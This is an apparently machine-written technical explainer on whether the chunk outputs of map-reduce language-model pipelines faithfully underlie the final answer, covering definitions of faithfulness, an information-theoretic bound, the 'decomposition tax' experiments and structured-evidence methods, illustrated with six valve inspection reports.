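# Faithfulness of intermediate outputs in map-reduce language model pipelines

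## How a map-reduce pipeline reaches an answer, and what "faithful" means for its intermediate outputs

A map-reduce pipeline produces an answer from a text that is too long for a language model to read well at once. Software splits the text into pieces, a language model reads each piece separately and writes a short text about it, and a last step combines the short texts into one answer. The name comes from data processing, where "map" means applying one operation to every item in a collection and "reduce" means combining the results into a single value. People use these pipelines to summarize large sets of documents, answer questions about case files and search logs that they don't have time to read.

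A reader who doubts the final answer can also look for its basis in the short intermediate outputs, which is much less work than rereading the source. This check is useful only if the answer came from those outputs. The combining step may have omitted part of them, added to them, or reached the answer some other way, and a reader can rarely tell which from the answer alone. Researchers discuss this problem as "faithfulness", a word with two quite different meanings in the literature.

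### From chunks to an answer

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model's context window is the number of tokens it can handle in one call. Window sizes vary widely. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) uses a Bengali summarization model with a window of 1,024 tokens, a page or two of text. OpenAI's documentation page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and Anthropic's page for *Claude Fable 5.1*, released in September 2026, lists one million.

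Many inputs that once needed splitting now fit in a million tokens, the length of several long novels, but some collections are still far too large. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a pipeline that processed 50 batches of 36 transcripts of AI agents in training. Each transcript was about 50,000 tokens long, for a total of roughly 90 million. One model call per transcript cut it to about 10,000 tokens, another call per batch merged the 36 summaries into a single 10,000-token summary, and a final call read the 50 batch summaries and proposed hypotheses about how the agents' behavior had changed. The final call read about one token of summary for every 180 tokens of transcript.

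Splitting can also improve quality, because models tend to use long inputs less well than short ones. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem as "context rot" in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*. But splitting does not always help. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on questions about documents supplied as page images. With all the pages in one request, the model scored 0.444 on documents under 100 pages and 0.204 on longer ones. A true map-reduce version, which put the question to each chunk of up to 100 pages and then combined the candidate answers, scored 0.193 on the longer documents. The paper's explanation is that splitting destroys context that spans chunks, and that the reduce step cannot recover evidence missing from every chunk's output. That is plausible, but an overall score cannot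 distinguish those failures from a reduce step that mishandled good candidates.

LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models, demonstrates the procedure in its tutorial *How to summarize text through parallelization*. The tutorial summarizes a public blog post from June 2023. A splitter cuts the post into 14 chunks of about 1,000 tokens each. The map call then sends each chunk to the model with the instruction "Write a concise summary of the following". These calls run in parallel, and each includes only one chunk.

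Next the code counts the tokens in the 14 summaries. If the total exceeds a limit, which the tutorial sets at 1,000, an optional collapse step sorts the summaries into groups that fit under the limit and has the model merge each group into one shorter summary. This repeats until the total fits. The reduce call then receives the remaining summaries, with an instruction to "distill it into a final, consolidated summary of the main themes". The tutorial's own run needed the collapse step. LangChain's *Summarize Text*, the JavaScript version, split the same post into only six chunks, and their summaries fit without collapsing.

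The collapse step in this code reuses the reduce prompt, so collapsed material goes through a request for "main themes" at least twice, and details that aren't themes can be lost each time. The final call's input also doesn't include the 14 original summaries, so a person who reads them is reading text at least one step removed from that input. The summaries may not be available to read unless the developer keeps them. LangChain's *MapReduceDocumentsChain*, a ready-made component that is now deprecated, has a setting that returns the map results along with the answer.

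The Bengali system in *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* repeats three sentences between neighboring chunks, so that a passage on the boundary keeps some of its context, and then uses a program to delete near-duplicate sentences before the reduce call. The overlap helps only near chunk boundaries. LangChain recommends map-reduce mainly when each piece makes sense without the ones before it, and suggests that for a novel it may work better to update one running summary after each piece.

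### The pipeline in symbols, and six inspection reports

When the task is to answer a question, the map call usually gets the question too. The example in LangChain's *Map reduce* has four one-line documents about two people and asks where and when one of them, Harrison, obtained his degree. One document gives the university and another gives the year, and the final answer joins them. In general:

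Mᵢ = f(q, Cᵢ) for i = 1, …, n

Y = R(q, M₁, …, Mₙ)

Here q is the question or task, n is the number of chunks, and Cᵢ is the text of chunk i. For plain summarization, q is the fixed instruction to summarize. The function f is the map call, meaning the model together with its prompt. The chunk output Mᵢ is the summary, extraction or partial answer that one map call writes about Cᵢ. R is the aggregator, which can be another model call or an ordinary program, and Y is the final answer. Both f and R can involve chance, since models usually pick their words partly at random. A collapse step adds another layer of texts between the chunk outputs and R.

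A pipeline is strict if R receives only the question and the chunk outputs, as in the second equation, and none of the source.

Suppose an engineer has six inspection reports from an industrial plant and asks how many record a valve failure. Each report is one chunk, and the map call writes a one-line note about each.

| Report | Chunk output | Valve failure? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relief valve failed to reseat; replaced. | Yes |
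| 2 | Corrosion on a flange; valves in order. | No |
| 3 | Isolation valve seized shut. | Yes |
| 4 | No defects found. | No |
| 5 | Pump seal leaking; valves passed their test. | No |
| 6 | Inlet valve failed during pressure test. | Yes |

The notes are accurate and the right answer is 3, but the pipeline's output still depends on the aggregator. The table below compares four aggregators, first on the original notes and then with note 6 changed to "No defects found", which reduces the count implied by the notes to 2.

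| Aggregator | Answer from the original notes | Answer after the change to note 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the failures in the notes | 3 | 2 |
| Drops the failure in note 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Invents a failure from note 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Outputs 3 whatever the notes contain | 3 | 3 |

On the original notes, the answers 2 and 4 contradict what the notes imply, and an engineer who counts the notes by hand will catch either one. The fourth aggregator is harder to catch because its answer is correct and agrees with the notes. Comparing the notes with the answer can't distinguish it from the aggregator that counts, but the change to note 6 does.

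### Two meanings of "faithful"

In research on summarization, a faithful text sticks to its source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted a summary as hallucinated if any span of words in it lacked support in the input document. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which garble material from the document, from extrinsic hallucinations, which add material the document does not contain. In one of their examples, models summarized a news story about a London mayoral candidate. One model called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", which the article does not support (intrinsic). Another dated the election to 2016, which was true but appeared nowhere in the article (extrinsic).

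The date example shows that "faithful" in this sense means accurate to the source, whether or not the source is true, so "source accuracy" is a clearer name. Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries they examined. Those summaries came from systems of 2020 and earlier, so the rate doesn't tell us how often current models hallucinate, but the definitions still apply. In a map-reduce pipeline, one can check each chunk output against its own chunk and the final answer against the whole source.

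Research on explaining models uses "faithful" differently. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the faithfulness of an explanation as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". The paper distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and warns that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In its example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive account of the reasons. If the model did not use those reasons, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

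Chunk outputs are supposed to be the material from which the aggregator makes the answer, not a justification written afterward, so they are not quite explanations in this sense. But people who audit a pipeline do treat them as an account of where the answer came from, so the same question applies. In practice, the question is whether the final answer changes as it should when the chunk outputs change, a causal property that can be called "dependence." *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) represents this as X → M → Y, where a model receives an input X, writes an intermediate structure M, such as a grading checklist, and then gives a decision Y. The paper calls the model faithful if relevant changes to M produce corresponding changes in Y. It stresses that agreement between M and Y does not establish this, because the model may have reached Y directly from X. Its models write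 one structure and still have access to the input when they decide, so the setting is related to map-reduce but is not a case of it, though the point about agreement does not depend on the architecture.

Source accuracy and dependence can each hold without the other. The aggregator that always outputs 3 does not depend on the notes, even though all six are accurate. Conversely, if report 2 mentions an old valve failure at a different plant and the map call mistakes it for a new one, note 2 will wrongly record a new failure. An aggregator that counts correctly depends on the notes as it should, so it outputs 4, which is wrong. Given the same notes, the always-3 aggregator would output the correct answer even though the pipeline has neither source accuracy nor dependence.

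Dependence also comes in degrees. The aggregator that drops note 3 responds properly to the change in note 6, and if it also responds properly to changes in the other four, it depends on five of the six notes. Jacovi and Goldberg argued for a graded view of faithfulness, on the grounds that almost any explanation method will fail a strict yes-or-no test somewhere. Users need to know whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. Depending on five of the six notes may be enough for a rough summary of six reports, but not for a count of safety failures.

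### What a strict pipeline guarantees

Hiding the source from the aggregator seems to settle whether the chunk outputs are faithful, since anything specific to these particular reports can then reach the answer only through those outputs. Information theory makes this idea precise. The entropy H(X) measures, in bits, how uncertain a quantity X is, and H(X | Y) measures the uncertainty left once Y is known. *Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025) defines the mutual information between X and Y as I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

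Write C for all the chunks together and M for all the chunk outputs. In a strict pipeline, once the question and the chunk outputs are fixed, the source has no further influence on the answer. In symbols C → M → Y is a Markov chain, given q. The data-processing inequality then applies, and its proof is short. The information that M and Y jointly carry about C splits in two ways:

I(C; M, Y | q) = I(C; M | q) + I(C; Y | M, q)

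I(C; M, Y | q) = I(C; Y | q) + I(C; M | Y, q)

The last term of the first line is zero, because Y has no link to C except through M. The last term of the second line cannot be negative. Putting the lines together gives

I(C; Y | q) ≤ I(C; M | q).

The answer can carry no more information about the chunks than the chunk outputs do. Tulsiani proves this bound for the case without a question. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) states the version conditioned on the question q, which is needed here because every step of the pipeline receives q. If there is a collapse step, the bound applies again at that layer, so each round of merging can lower the limit or leave it unchanged.

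If each of the six reports independently has an even chance of recording a valve failure, accurate notes carry 6 bits of information about which reports record one. The count of those reports carries about 2.3 bits, because it doesn't identify them. If the map call always leaves out what report 6 says about valves, the notes carry at most 5 bits, and an aggregator that has only the notes and the question can only guess whether report 6 records a failure.

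Tran and Kiela (2026) argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that the best possible error rate with the full context is never worse than the best possible rate with the map outputs alone, because anyone who holds the full context could run the map calls privately and apply the same aggregator. This assumes an ideal reader. Real models handle long contexts imperfectly, so they can still answer better from good notes on each part than from the whole document. In Tran and Kiela's experiments, a single model generally did at least as well as several models passing messages when both had the same budget of reasoning tokens. Those multi-model systems divided up the work on a question, not a long document, so the result applies to map-reduce only indirectly.

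Results from He and colleagues are consistent with the idea that the early steps of a pipeline limit how accurate its final answer can be. They paired small "compressor" models, which condense a text with respect to a question, with larger "predictor" models, which answer from the condensed version. On a set of clinical records, enlarging the compressor from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters improved accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the predictor from 70 billion to 405 billion improved it by only 12%. The compressors' errors divided almost evenly among wrong answers, missing answers, and missing details. Most of these tests used one compressor for each text, which makes them close to a single branch of a map-reduce pipeline. The same paper also built a research assistant in which one predictor combines the outputs of many compressors, which is much closer to a full map-reduce pipeline.

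Some published systems are strict but use a chain of calls instead of splitting the input into chunks. In *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026), one model call writes a neutral report on a text, a second assesses the report, and a third reads only the assessment and assigns a label. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ran mathematics problems through three or four stages, and in its strict condition each stage after the first read only the previous stage's output. This condition is harsher than a strict map-reduce pipeline, where the aggregator still sees the question in its original words.

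### How an answer can bypass the chunk outputs

The inequality sets an upper limit but no lower one. The aggregator that always outputs 3 carries zero bits about the reports, which satisfies the six-bit limit. With even chances for each report, it is also right in 20 cases out of 64, because 3 is the most common count. Jacovi and Goldberg cautioned against trusting "inherently interpretable" designs before they have been tested. A strict pipeline is a design of that kind, and nothing in its structure forces the aggregator to use what it receives.

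An aggregator that ignores the notes can still draw on the question, since its wording often hints at the answer and general knowledge can supply the rest. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long case files, put all 1,604 of its questions to three models without the files and told the models to abstain if unsure. For 190 questions (11.8%), at least two of the three models answered correctly, and *RECON* removed those questions. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test on long documents, reports average accuracy of 0.73 with the document and 0.31 without it. The questions that models could still answer without the document tended to concern well-known facts, such as the 2030 date for international malaria targets. Models mostly failed on questions about details specific to one document. Neither test involved a map-reduce pipeline, but a model that sees only the question is in the same position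 as an aggregator that ignores its notes.

The other place is the model's memory, because a model may be able to reproduce a source that was part of its training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 appeared to have memorized most of several books, and some books entirely. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered two whole novels almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of them *1984*. These extreme cases are probably a poor guide to ordinary documents. A plant's private inspection reports are unlikely to be in anyone's training data, but a classic novel or the blog post in the LangChain tutorial may well be. The tutorial's reduce prompt also does not tell the model to use only the summaries.

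Memory can also let a model use information that a note carries in the mathematical sense but that a person can't read on the page. Suppose note 1 gave the plant's name and the date, and the aggregator's model had memorized that plant's reports. The name and date would be enough for the model to recall the rest, and the answer could include facts that an auditor would not find in any of the six notes. The inequality would still hold, because a note that uniquely identifies a document carries, statistically, all the information in it.

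A correct answer doesn't show how the model produced it. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) makes this point about ordinary question answering, where accuracy doesn't show whether a model given a document used it or relied on prior expectations or memory. The same problem arises at the last step of a map-reduce pipeline.

Developers sometimes deliberately add another route from the source to the answer by re-grounding, which means showing a later stage the original input again. Bu and colleagues placed the original problem above the previous stage's output, which recovered up to 40.5 percentage points of accuracy on one model. In a map-reduce pipeline, re-grounding changes the second equation to Y = R(q, M₁, …, Mₙ, C). The answer can now depend directly on the source, so the term I(C; Y | M, q) no longer has to be zero, and the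 proof fails at that step. If note 6 had missed the valve failure, a re-grounded aggregator could find it in report 6 and correctly output 3, while the engineer checking the notes would count 2.

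## What is lost between the chunk outputs and the aggregator

A chunk output can be accurate and still leave out something the aggregator needs. Each map call selects what to include without access to the other chunks, and in a strict pipeline the aggregator can't go back to the source for omitted details. This is why re-grounding can recover accuracy.

A yes or no from each of the six inspection reports is enough to count valve failures, but other questions need more. Suppose report 6 records that the inlet valve failed because a faulty isolation valve had let pressure build up. A note that lists both faults without connecting them is accurate, but it doesn't give the aggregator the cause. Or suppose the engineer asks whether the plant is using any recalled valves. Report 2 gives the batch number of a newly fitted valve, and report 5 mentions that the manufacturer has recalled that batch.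 Nothing in report 2 shows that the batch number matters, so the map call on that report leaves it out. The aggregator then receives the recall but no evidence that it affects this plant.

Reports can also conflict. If reports 4 and 6 describe the same valve, the aggregator has one note that records no defects and another that records a failure. The inspection dates might show which to believe, but neither note includes a date.

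*LLM×MapReduce* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the batch-number problem an inter-chunk dependency and the disagreement an inter-chunk conflict. The missing "because" is a simpler loss, since both facts and the link between them were in one chunk. In all these cases, checking each note against its own report would find no errors.

### Correct answers to the wrong subquestion

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, give the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose the list is split into two chunks, one containing 3, 8 and 9 and the other 5, 7 and 12, and each map call is asked for the second-smallest number in its chunk. The calls correctly answer 8 and 7. The second-smallest number in the full list is 5, which appears in neither output, so even a perfect aggregator will miss it.

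The paper solves this by having each map call return the two smallest numbers in its chunk. The aggregator then receives 3, 8, 5 and 7, and can pick 5. This always works, because the second-smallest number overall must be among the two smallest in its own chunk. In general, a chunk output is sufficient for a question if the aggregator could use it to reach the right answer whatever the other chunks contained.

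Some questions need much longer outputs than others. Finding the k-th smallest number by the same method requires each map call to return the k smallest numbers in its chunk. For the median of a long list, k is half the list's length, so every map call would have to return its whole chunk and the pipeline would compress nothing.

### Task, model and aggregator errors

Xu and colleagues divide a pipeline's error into parts. They treat the right answer as a product of local contributions, one from each chunk, plus a remainder that depends on how the chunks fit together. In the notation used above, where Cᵢ is the text of chunk i:

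Right answer = ∏ g\*(Cᵢ) + φ_task

Pipeline's answer = ∏ fᵢ\*(Cᵢ) + Φ_model + Φ_agg

Here g\*(Cᵢ) is the true contribution of chunk i, and fᵢ\*(Cᵢ) is what a map call would write if it made no mistakes. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the error:

Error = [∏ fᵢ\*(Cᵢ) − ∏ g\*(Cᵢ)] + Φ_model + Φ_agg − φ_task

The model term, Φ_model, covers mistakes that the map calls make in reading their chunks. The aggregator term, Φ_agg, covers whatever the combining step changes. The task term, φ_task, is the part of the correct answer that depends on more than one chunk. The bracketed expression is zero if the map prompt specifies the right output.

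The product fits some questions exactly. If the engineer asks whether all six reports are free of valve failures, each report contributes 1 if it is clean and 0 if it is not, and the product is 1 only when all six are clean. No cross-chunk part remains, so φ_task is zero. For summaries, the product is only schematic because text can't be multiplied, so the equation is more useful as a checklist than for calculation.

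An aggregator that combined the local contributions perfectly and did nothing else would have Φ_agg = 0, but the error would still include −φ_task. To cancel that term, the aggregator has to work out the cross-chunk part itself, which it can do only if the chunk outputs contain the necessary material. According to the paper, when the task term is large and the aggregator doesn't reprocess the source, the aggregator's error may grow with the task term.

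The paper's argument for splitting depends on the model term. It assumes that a model's error increases faster than linearly with input length, and proves that splitting then beats a single call on a long enough input, provided the other terms stay bounded. The result depends mainly on that last condition, which excludes exactly the tasks whose chunks depend heavily on each other. The growth assumption also can't hold at every input length, at least when error is measured by accuracy, because the error rate can't exceed 100%.

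The experiments use true map-reduce pipelines with a strict aggregator. The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on inputs of 128,000 tokens. "Key lookup" means finding the value stored under a given key in a long list, and "character guessing" means identifying which character's name is hidden in a script.

| Task | One call | 64K chunks | 16K chunks | 1K chunks |
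|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key lookup (accuracy) | 0.15 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Number finding (accuracy) | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Open questions (F1) | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Summarization (ROUGE) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Character guessing (accuracy) | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Splitting barely hurts key lookup, because one chunk contains the whole answer. Open questions and summaries do best with intermediate chunk sizes, which suggests that very small chunks separate facts that belong together. Character guessing gets steadily worse as chunks shrink, because clues to a speaker's identity are spread through the conversation. Overlapping neighboring chunks by 1,000 tokens did not improve character guessing at either chunk size tested, and with 16K chunks it lowered the score on open questions from 0.63 to 0.54.

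Llama with 16K chunks also beat GPT-4o in a single call on number finding, by 0.57 to 0.33. These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably handle 128,000 tokens much better. The length at which splitting starts to help has therefore likely changed, although the clues in a script still depend on each other.

### Who writes the prompts

Xu and colleagues also tested whether better prompts reduce the aggregator's error. In the manual version, each map call performs the original task on its own chunk, and the aggregator gets a plain instruction to combine the results. In the planned version, another model, Qwen2.5-72B, writes separate prompts for the map calls and the aggregator from the original task, then revises them once based on failures on validation examples. The planner's prompts did visibly better on number finding and on multiple-choice questions about long documents, but the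 paper shows this gap only as a shaded area on a chart, without scores.

The planner also rewrites the map prompts, so the gap that the paper treats as a measure of aggregator noise also reflects changes to the map step. In the second-smallest-number example, the decisive change is the instruction to return two numbers instead of one. The aggregator under the manual prompts may have handled its input correctly. At least part of the error the paper attributes to the aggregator therefore comes from information that never reached it, and a developer who installed a stronger aggregator in response would be fixing the wrong step.

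A planner can also cause losses. One of the paper's examples is a multiple-choice question about how people plan to dress for a master's graduation. The planner's prompt instructs each map call to concentrate on details relevant to "one specific option". If a chunk has evidence for two options, a map call that follows this instruction will leave one out. The matching aggregator prompt calls for an overview of trends and preferences instead of the letter of the best answer.

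### The decomposition tax

The experiments above vary text length and the number of calls together. Bu and colleagues isolated the loss between stages more cleanly, though in sequential mathematics pipelines rather than map-reduce ones. Their main pipeline has four calls. The first reads a problem and lists its numerical quantities and the question to be answered. Each later call works from the text it receives, and the last gives the answer.

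They ran every pipeline in two versions: the strict one described earlier, and a "full" one that re-grounds every later call in the original problem. The model, the instructions, the number of calls and the limit on output length are the same in both. The "decomposition tax" is the difference in accuracy:

TAX = acc(full) − acc(strict)

The study covered 21 open-weight models with 1 billion to 24 billion parameters. Its benchmarks were GSM-Hard, a harder rewrite of a set of school-level word problems, and MATH-500, a set of more advanced problems. For each combination of model, pipeline and benchmark, called a cell, the study compared the two versions on the same 200 problems.

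The largest tax in the main set of tests came from gemma-3-12B, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, on MATH-500. It solved 15.0% of the problems in the strict version and 55.5% in the full version, a tax of 40.5 points. In a single call without the pipeline, it solved 79.5%. Re-grounding recovered about 63% of what the strict pipeline had lost, which was also the median recovery across the 322 cells where a single call led the strict version by more than five points. The remaining loss shows that splitting a problem up can reduce accuracy even when every stage can see all of it.

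Twenty models ran the four-stage pipeline on each benchmark. The estimated accuracy loss was clearly above zero for 17 of them on MATH-500 and for 16 on GSM-Hard. Of the 118 main tests, 70 stayed significant after a standard correction for multiple tests, and 54 after a stricter one. Newer models still lost accuracy, including gemma-4-12B, which solved 86.5% of MATH-500 in one call and had an estimated loss of 37.0 points.

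Bu and colleagues tested whether the full version does better just because its prompts are longer. They blanked out all but at most one word of the original problem and kept the layout and word count. This placebo had at least 60% of the extra tokens, yet accuracy fell by 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0 points on the three models tested. They ran the placebo only on GSM-Hard, not on the benchmark with the largest tax. They also did not test a strict pipeline that uses the extra tokens for something useful, such as a second attempt.

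Giving the later calls half the words of the problem recovered almost none of the lost performance, while giving them three quarters recovered 40%, 31% and 15% of it on three models. This makes sense for mathematics, where a problem with one condition missing is often unsolvable. It also suggests that the fraction of a source a note preserves is a poor guide to the note's usefulness.

### Keeping the relationships

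What the first call leaves out depends heavily on its instructions. Bu and colleagues compared a "condensing" instruction, to extract the numerical quantities and the question, with a "preserving" one, to also extract "every relationship stated between them". Suppose Ben has 15 apples, Anna has 12 more than twice that number, and the question is how many Anna has. A condensed list might read "12, 2, 15; find Anna's apples". Every number is right, but the list fits both the correct calculation, 2 × 15 + 12 = 42, and an incorrect one, 2 × (15 + 12) = 54.

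Across the main tests, pipelines with a condensing instruction had an average tax of 15.2 points, against 3.9 for those with a preserving one. The condensing pipelines also wrote lists while the preserving ones wrote prose, so the researchers varied the two separately in a three-stage pipeline. These are the taxes for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, in percentage points:

| First call's instruction | Prose | List |
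|---|---|---|
| Keep the relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

With a list, the clause about relationships cut the tax from 36.5 points to 7.0. It lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. The effect of format was less consistent across models. Prose probably helps because it is hard to write a sentence without saying how its parts are connected, but this is a guess.

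The result also depends on the wording. Rewriting this three-stage pipeline without mathematical vocabulary reduced the loss from the condensing list by 11.5 to 35 points on each of the seven models that had shown a loss. Asking for "numerical quantities" may be an especially bad way to summarize problems that aren't mainly about numbers. In the four-stage pipeline, though, the loss remained on four of five models after the rewording.

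Map-reduce developers can reduce this loss by prompting the map call for causes, conditions, dates and comparisons as well as facts. This won't preserve the batch number in report 2, because the number relates to a different report that isn't in that map call's input.

### Where to show the problem again

Bu and colleagues found that if only one later call can see the original problem, it should be the call after the information loss rather than an earlier one, even though later calls build on the earlier one's output. They built pipelines in which the second call's output was lossy, then re-grounded either the second or the third call by giving it the original problem. Re-grounding the third call did better for all seven models on both benchmarks. With gemma-3-12B, it recovered 23.5 of the 25.0 points available on MATH-500, while re-grounding the second call reduced accuracy by 2.5 points.

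In a map-reduce pipeline, detail is lost in the chunk outputs before the aggregator runs. Giving the map calls more context may help them select what to include, but the aggregator can't use any detail they omit unless it gets that detail another way. Giving the aggregator the whole source is often impossible because the source is too long, and it makes the answer harder to audit through the chunk outputs.

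The researchers mostly failed to predict which stages would lose accuracy. Before running the tests, they wrote down a rule that a stage should lose accuracy if its instructions say to output only an expression, but not if they allow it to reason through the problem again. They also sealed predictions for two new pipelines. On one, the stage allowed to reason had the larger loss on all four models, including 46.0 points against 9.0 on gemma-3-12B. Of the four predictions meant to decide between this rule and a simpler alternative, three failed and the fourth was void. Letting a stage reason evidently doesn't help much when it lacks the facts it needs.

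Other predictions also failed. The researchers expected half the problem to recover at least 30% of the tax, but it recovered less. They expected the causes of the tax on MATH-500 to be the same in older and newer models, but in gemma-4-12B what the receiving stage was allowed to do mattered much more than what the sending stage wrote. They also predicted early on that preserving instructions would carry no tax, but one preserving pipeline had a tax of 34 points. They withdrew the set of predictions containing that one without formally scoring it, and they defined the final grouping of tests only after the experiments had ended. The main effect is large enough that it is hard to attribute to the late grouping, but the finer claims about causes deserve more caution.

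### How far the numbers carry over

The paper warns against over-applying its results, and specifically against assuming that the 40.5-point figure holds outside mathematics. On LastLetter, the only non-mathematical task that could be measured cleanly, the tax was smaller in all four comparisons across two models. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's tax was 27.0 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on LastLetter. The paper also cites an earlier comparison by Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) on four question-answering tasks, where accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.8% when a model answered each subquestion in a separate context, though that experiment changed both the number of calls and what each call could see.

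Map-reduce differs from these pipelines in ways that could make the loss smaller or larger. Bu and colleagues had to exclude one multiple-choice benchmark because the first call discarded the answer options, so the last call couldn't pick a letter. A normal map-reduce aggregator wouldn't have that problem because it still has the question. On the other hand, the first call in their pipelines reads the entire problem and could in principle write down every relationship, which a map call can't do because it reads only one chunk. The study's models are also small by current standards, and models that did better in the strict version tended to have a smaller loss. The safest thing to carry over is the method of running the aggregator with and without the source, on inputs short enough to allow both, and measuring the difference.

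### Passing the evidence along with the answer

*LLM×MapReduce* tries to reduce the loss without showing the aggregator the source. It follows the same map, collapse and reduce steps as LangChain's code, but each map call fills in a fixed form with four parts:

- the facts from the chunk that are relevant to the question
- a rationale explaining how those facts lead to an answer
- the answer itself, or "NO INFORMATION"
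- a confidence score out of 5

The collapse step writes its merged results in the same form, so the aggregator always receives evidence as well as conclusions. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with LongAgent and Chain-of-Agents. In LongAgent, a leader model groups the answers from different chunks and picks one member of each group at random, which can discard the member that had the important evidence. Chain-of-Agents reads the chunks in order and keeps a running summary, in which later chunks can overwrite earlier clues.

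The confidence scores are meant to settle conflicts. Each map call runs independently, so a 4 from one call might mean the same as a 2 from another. The prompt therefore includes a worked example about a boy named Jerry, who can swim and wants to be an athlete. "Jerry can swim" gets 5 points because the text states it, "Jerry will become an athlete in the future" gets 3.5 because it is an inference, and "Jerry can play chess" gets 0.

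On InfiniteBench, a set of tasks with an average input of over 100,000 tokens, the system averaged 68.66 using Llama 3 70B, a model with a window of only 8,000 tokens. LongAgent averaged 53.81 with the same model. Zhou and colleagues then removed the two additions in turn:

| Version | Retrieval | English understanding | Code debugging | Number finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.56 | 41.23 | 62.94 | 91.43 |
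| No confidence calibration | 96.00 | 39.18 | 58.12 | 90.00 |
| No calibration or four-part form | 97.14 | 25.93 | 46.45 | 56.00 |

The form accounts for most of the benefit. Once calibration is gone, removing the form as well lowers scores by another 13 points on English understanding and 34 on number finding. Retrieval hardly changes, as expected for a task where a single chunk usually contains the whole answer. This is evidence from a true map-reduce pipeline that the aggregator does better when it receives the supporting facts. But the form also makes each map call write out its reasoning before answering, which could improve the chunk answers, and the ablation doesn't separate the two effects.

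The form does not fully prevent the kinds of loss described earlier. The pipeline drops any chunk whose output is "NO INFORMATION". For a question about recalled valves, the map call on report 2 could reasonably return that output, and the pipeline would then drop the batch number with the rest of the report. The "relevant facts" field helps with dependencies only if the map call identifies a fact as possibly relevant.

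Confidence scores measure how well a chunk supports an answer, not whether the chunk is right. They are useful when one chunk states something clearly and another only implies it. But if report 4 clearly states that a valve had no defects and report 6 clearly states that it failed, both answers should score 5. To resolve the contradiction, the aggregator needs information about which inspection came later or which inspector actually tested the valve, and the map prompt has to request it explicitly.

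### Bringing related chunks together earlier

*ToM* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree to bring related chunks together before the final step. A small model first turns each chunk into one or more subtrees of headings, summaries and original text. The system then groups the top entries of these subtrees by meaning, summarizes each group, and repeats the process on the summaries. Passages far apart in the document can end up in the same group.

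Reasoning runs from the bottom of the tree to the top. At each entry, a map call produces relevant facts, a rationale, an answer and a confidence score, much as in *LLM×MapReduce*. A reduce call then compares the results from neighboring entries, tries to resolve any conflicts, and passes the outcome up. If the grouping puts the recalled batch next to the newly fitted valve, one call can compare them before the details are lost. Grouping by similarity doesn't guarantee this, since a recall note and a routine maintenance record may not be very similar.

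With GPT-4o, ToM correctly answered 85% of 100 multiple-choice questions on documents averaging 184,000 tokens, against 72% for LongAgent. On open questions about similarly long documents, ToM scored 41.2 and LongAgent 38.0. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, however, ToM scored slightly below LongAgent on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. On the multiple-choice questions, removing ToM's confidence scores lowered its accuracy from 85% to 78%, a difference of seven questions, and removing the higher layers of summaries lowered it to 79%, a difference of six.

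To save computation, ToM can build its tree from only the chunks that a search tool ranks as most relevant to the question. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this may omit intermediate facts needed for questions with several steps, and that errors from early stages can spread upward. The tree also makes an audit harder, because a map call above the bottom layer reads the group's summary as well as the results from below. Information from the source can therefore reach the final answer through that summary without appearing in the bottom-level outputs.

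## How merging adds or distorts content

An aggregator can write something that none of the chunk outputs supports, even when those outputs are accurate and complete. It has to turn separate outputs into connected prose, which expresses relations such as the order of events, their causes, who was involved, and how widespread a problem is. If the chunk outputs leave those relations out, the aggregator may supply them itself.

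Suppose the engineer with the six inspection reports asks for a short paragraph on the plant's valves instead of a count. Notes 2 and 5 again record valves in good order. The other four are:

- Note 1: Relief valve failed to reseat on 3 March. Ortiz replaced it.
- Note 3: Isolation valve seized shut on 3 March. Lind and Ortiz inspected it, and she advised replacing it.
- Note 4: Inlet valve in good order.
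- Note 6: Inlet valve failed during pressure test.

The aggregator writes: "The reports show that the plant's valves are failing. In an incident on 3 March, the isolation valve seized shut, which made the relief valve fail. Ortiz advised replacing the isolation valve. The inlet valve was in good order until it failed a pressure test."

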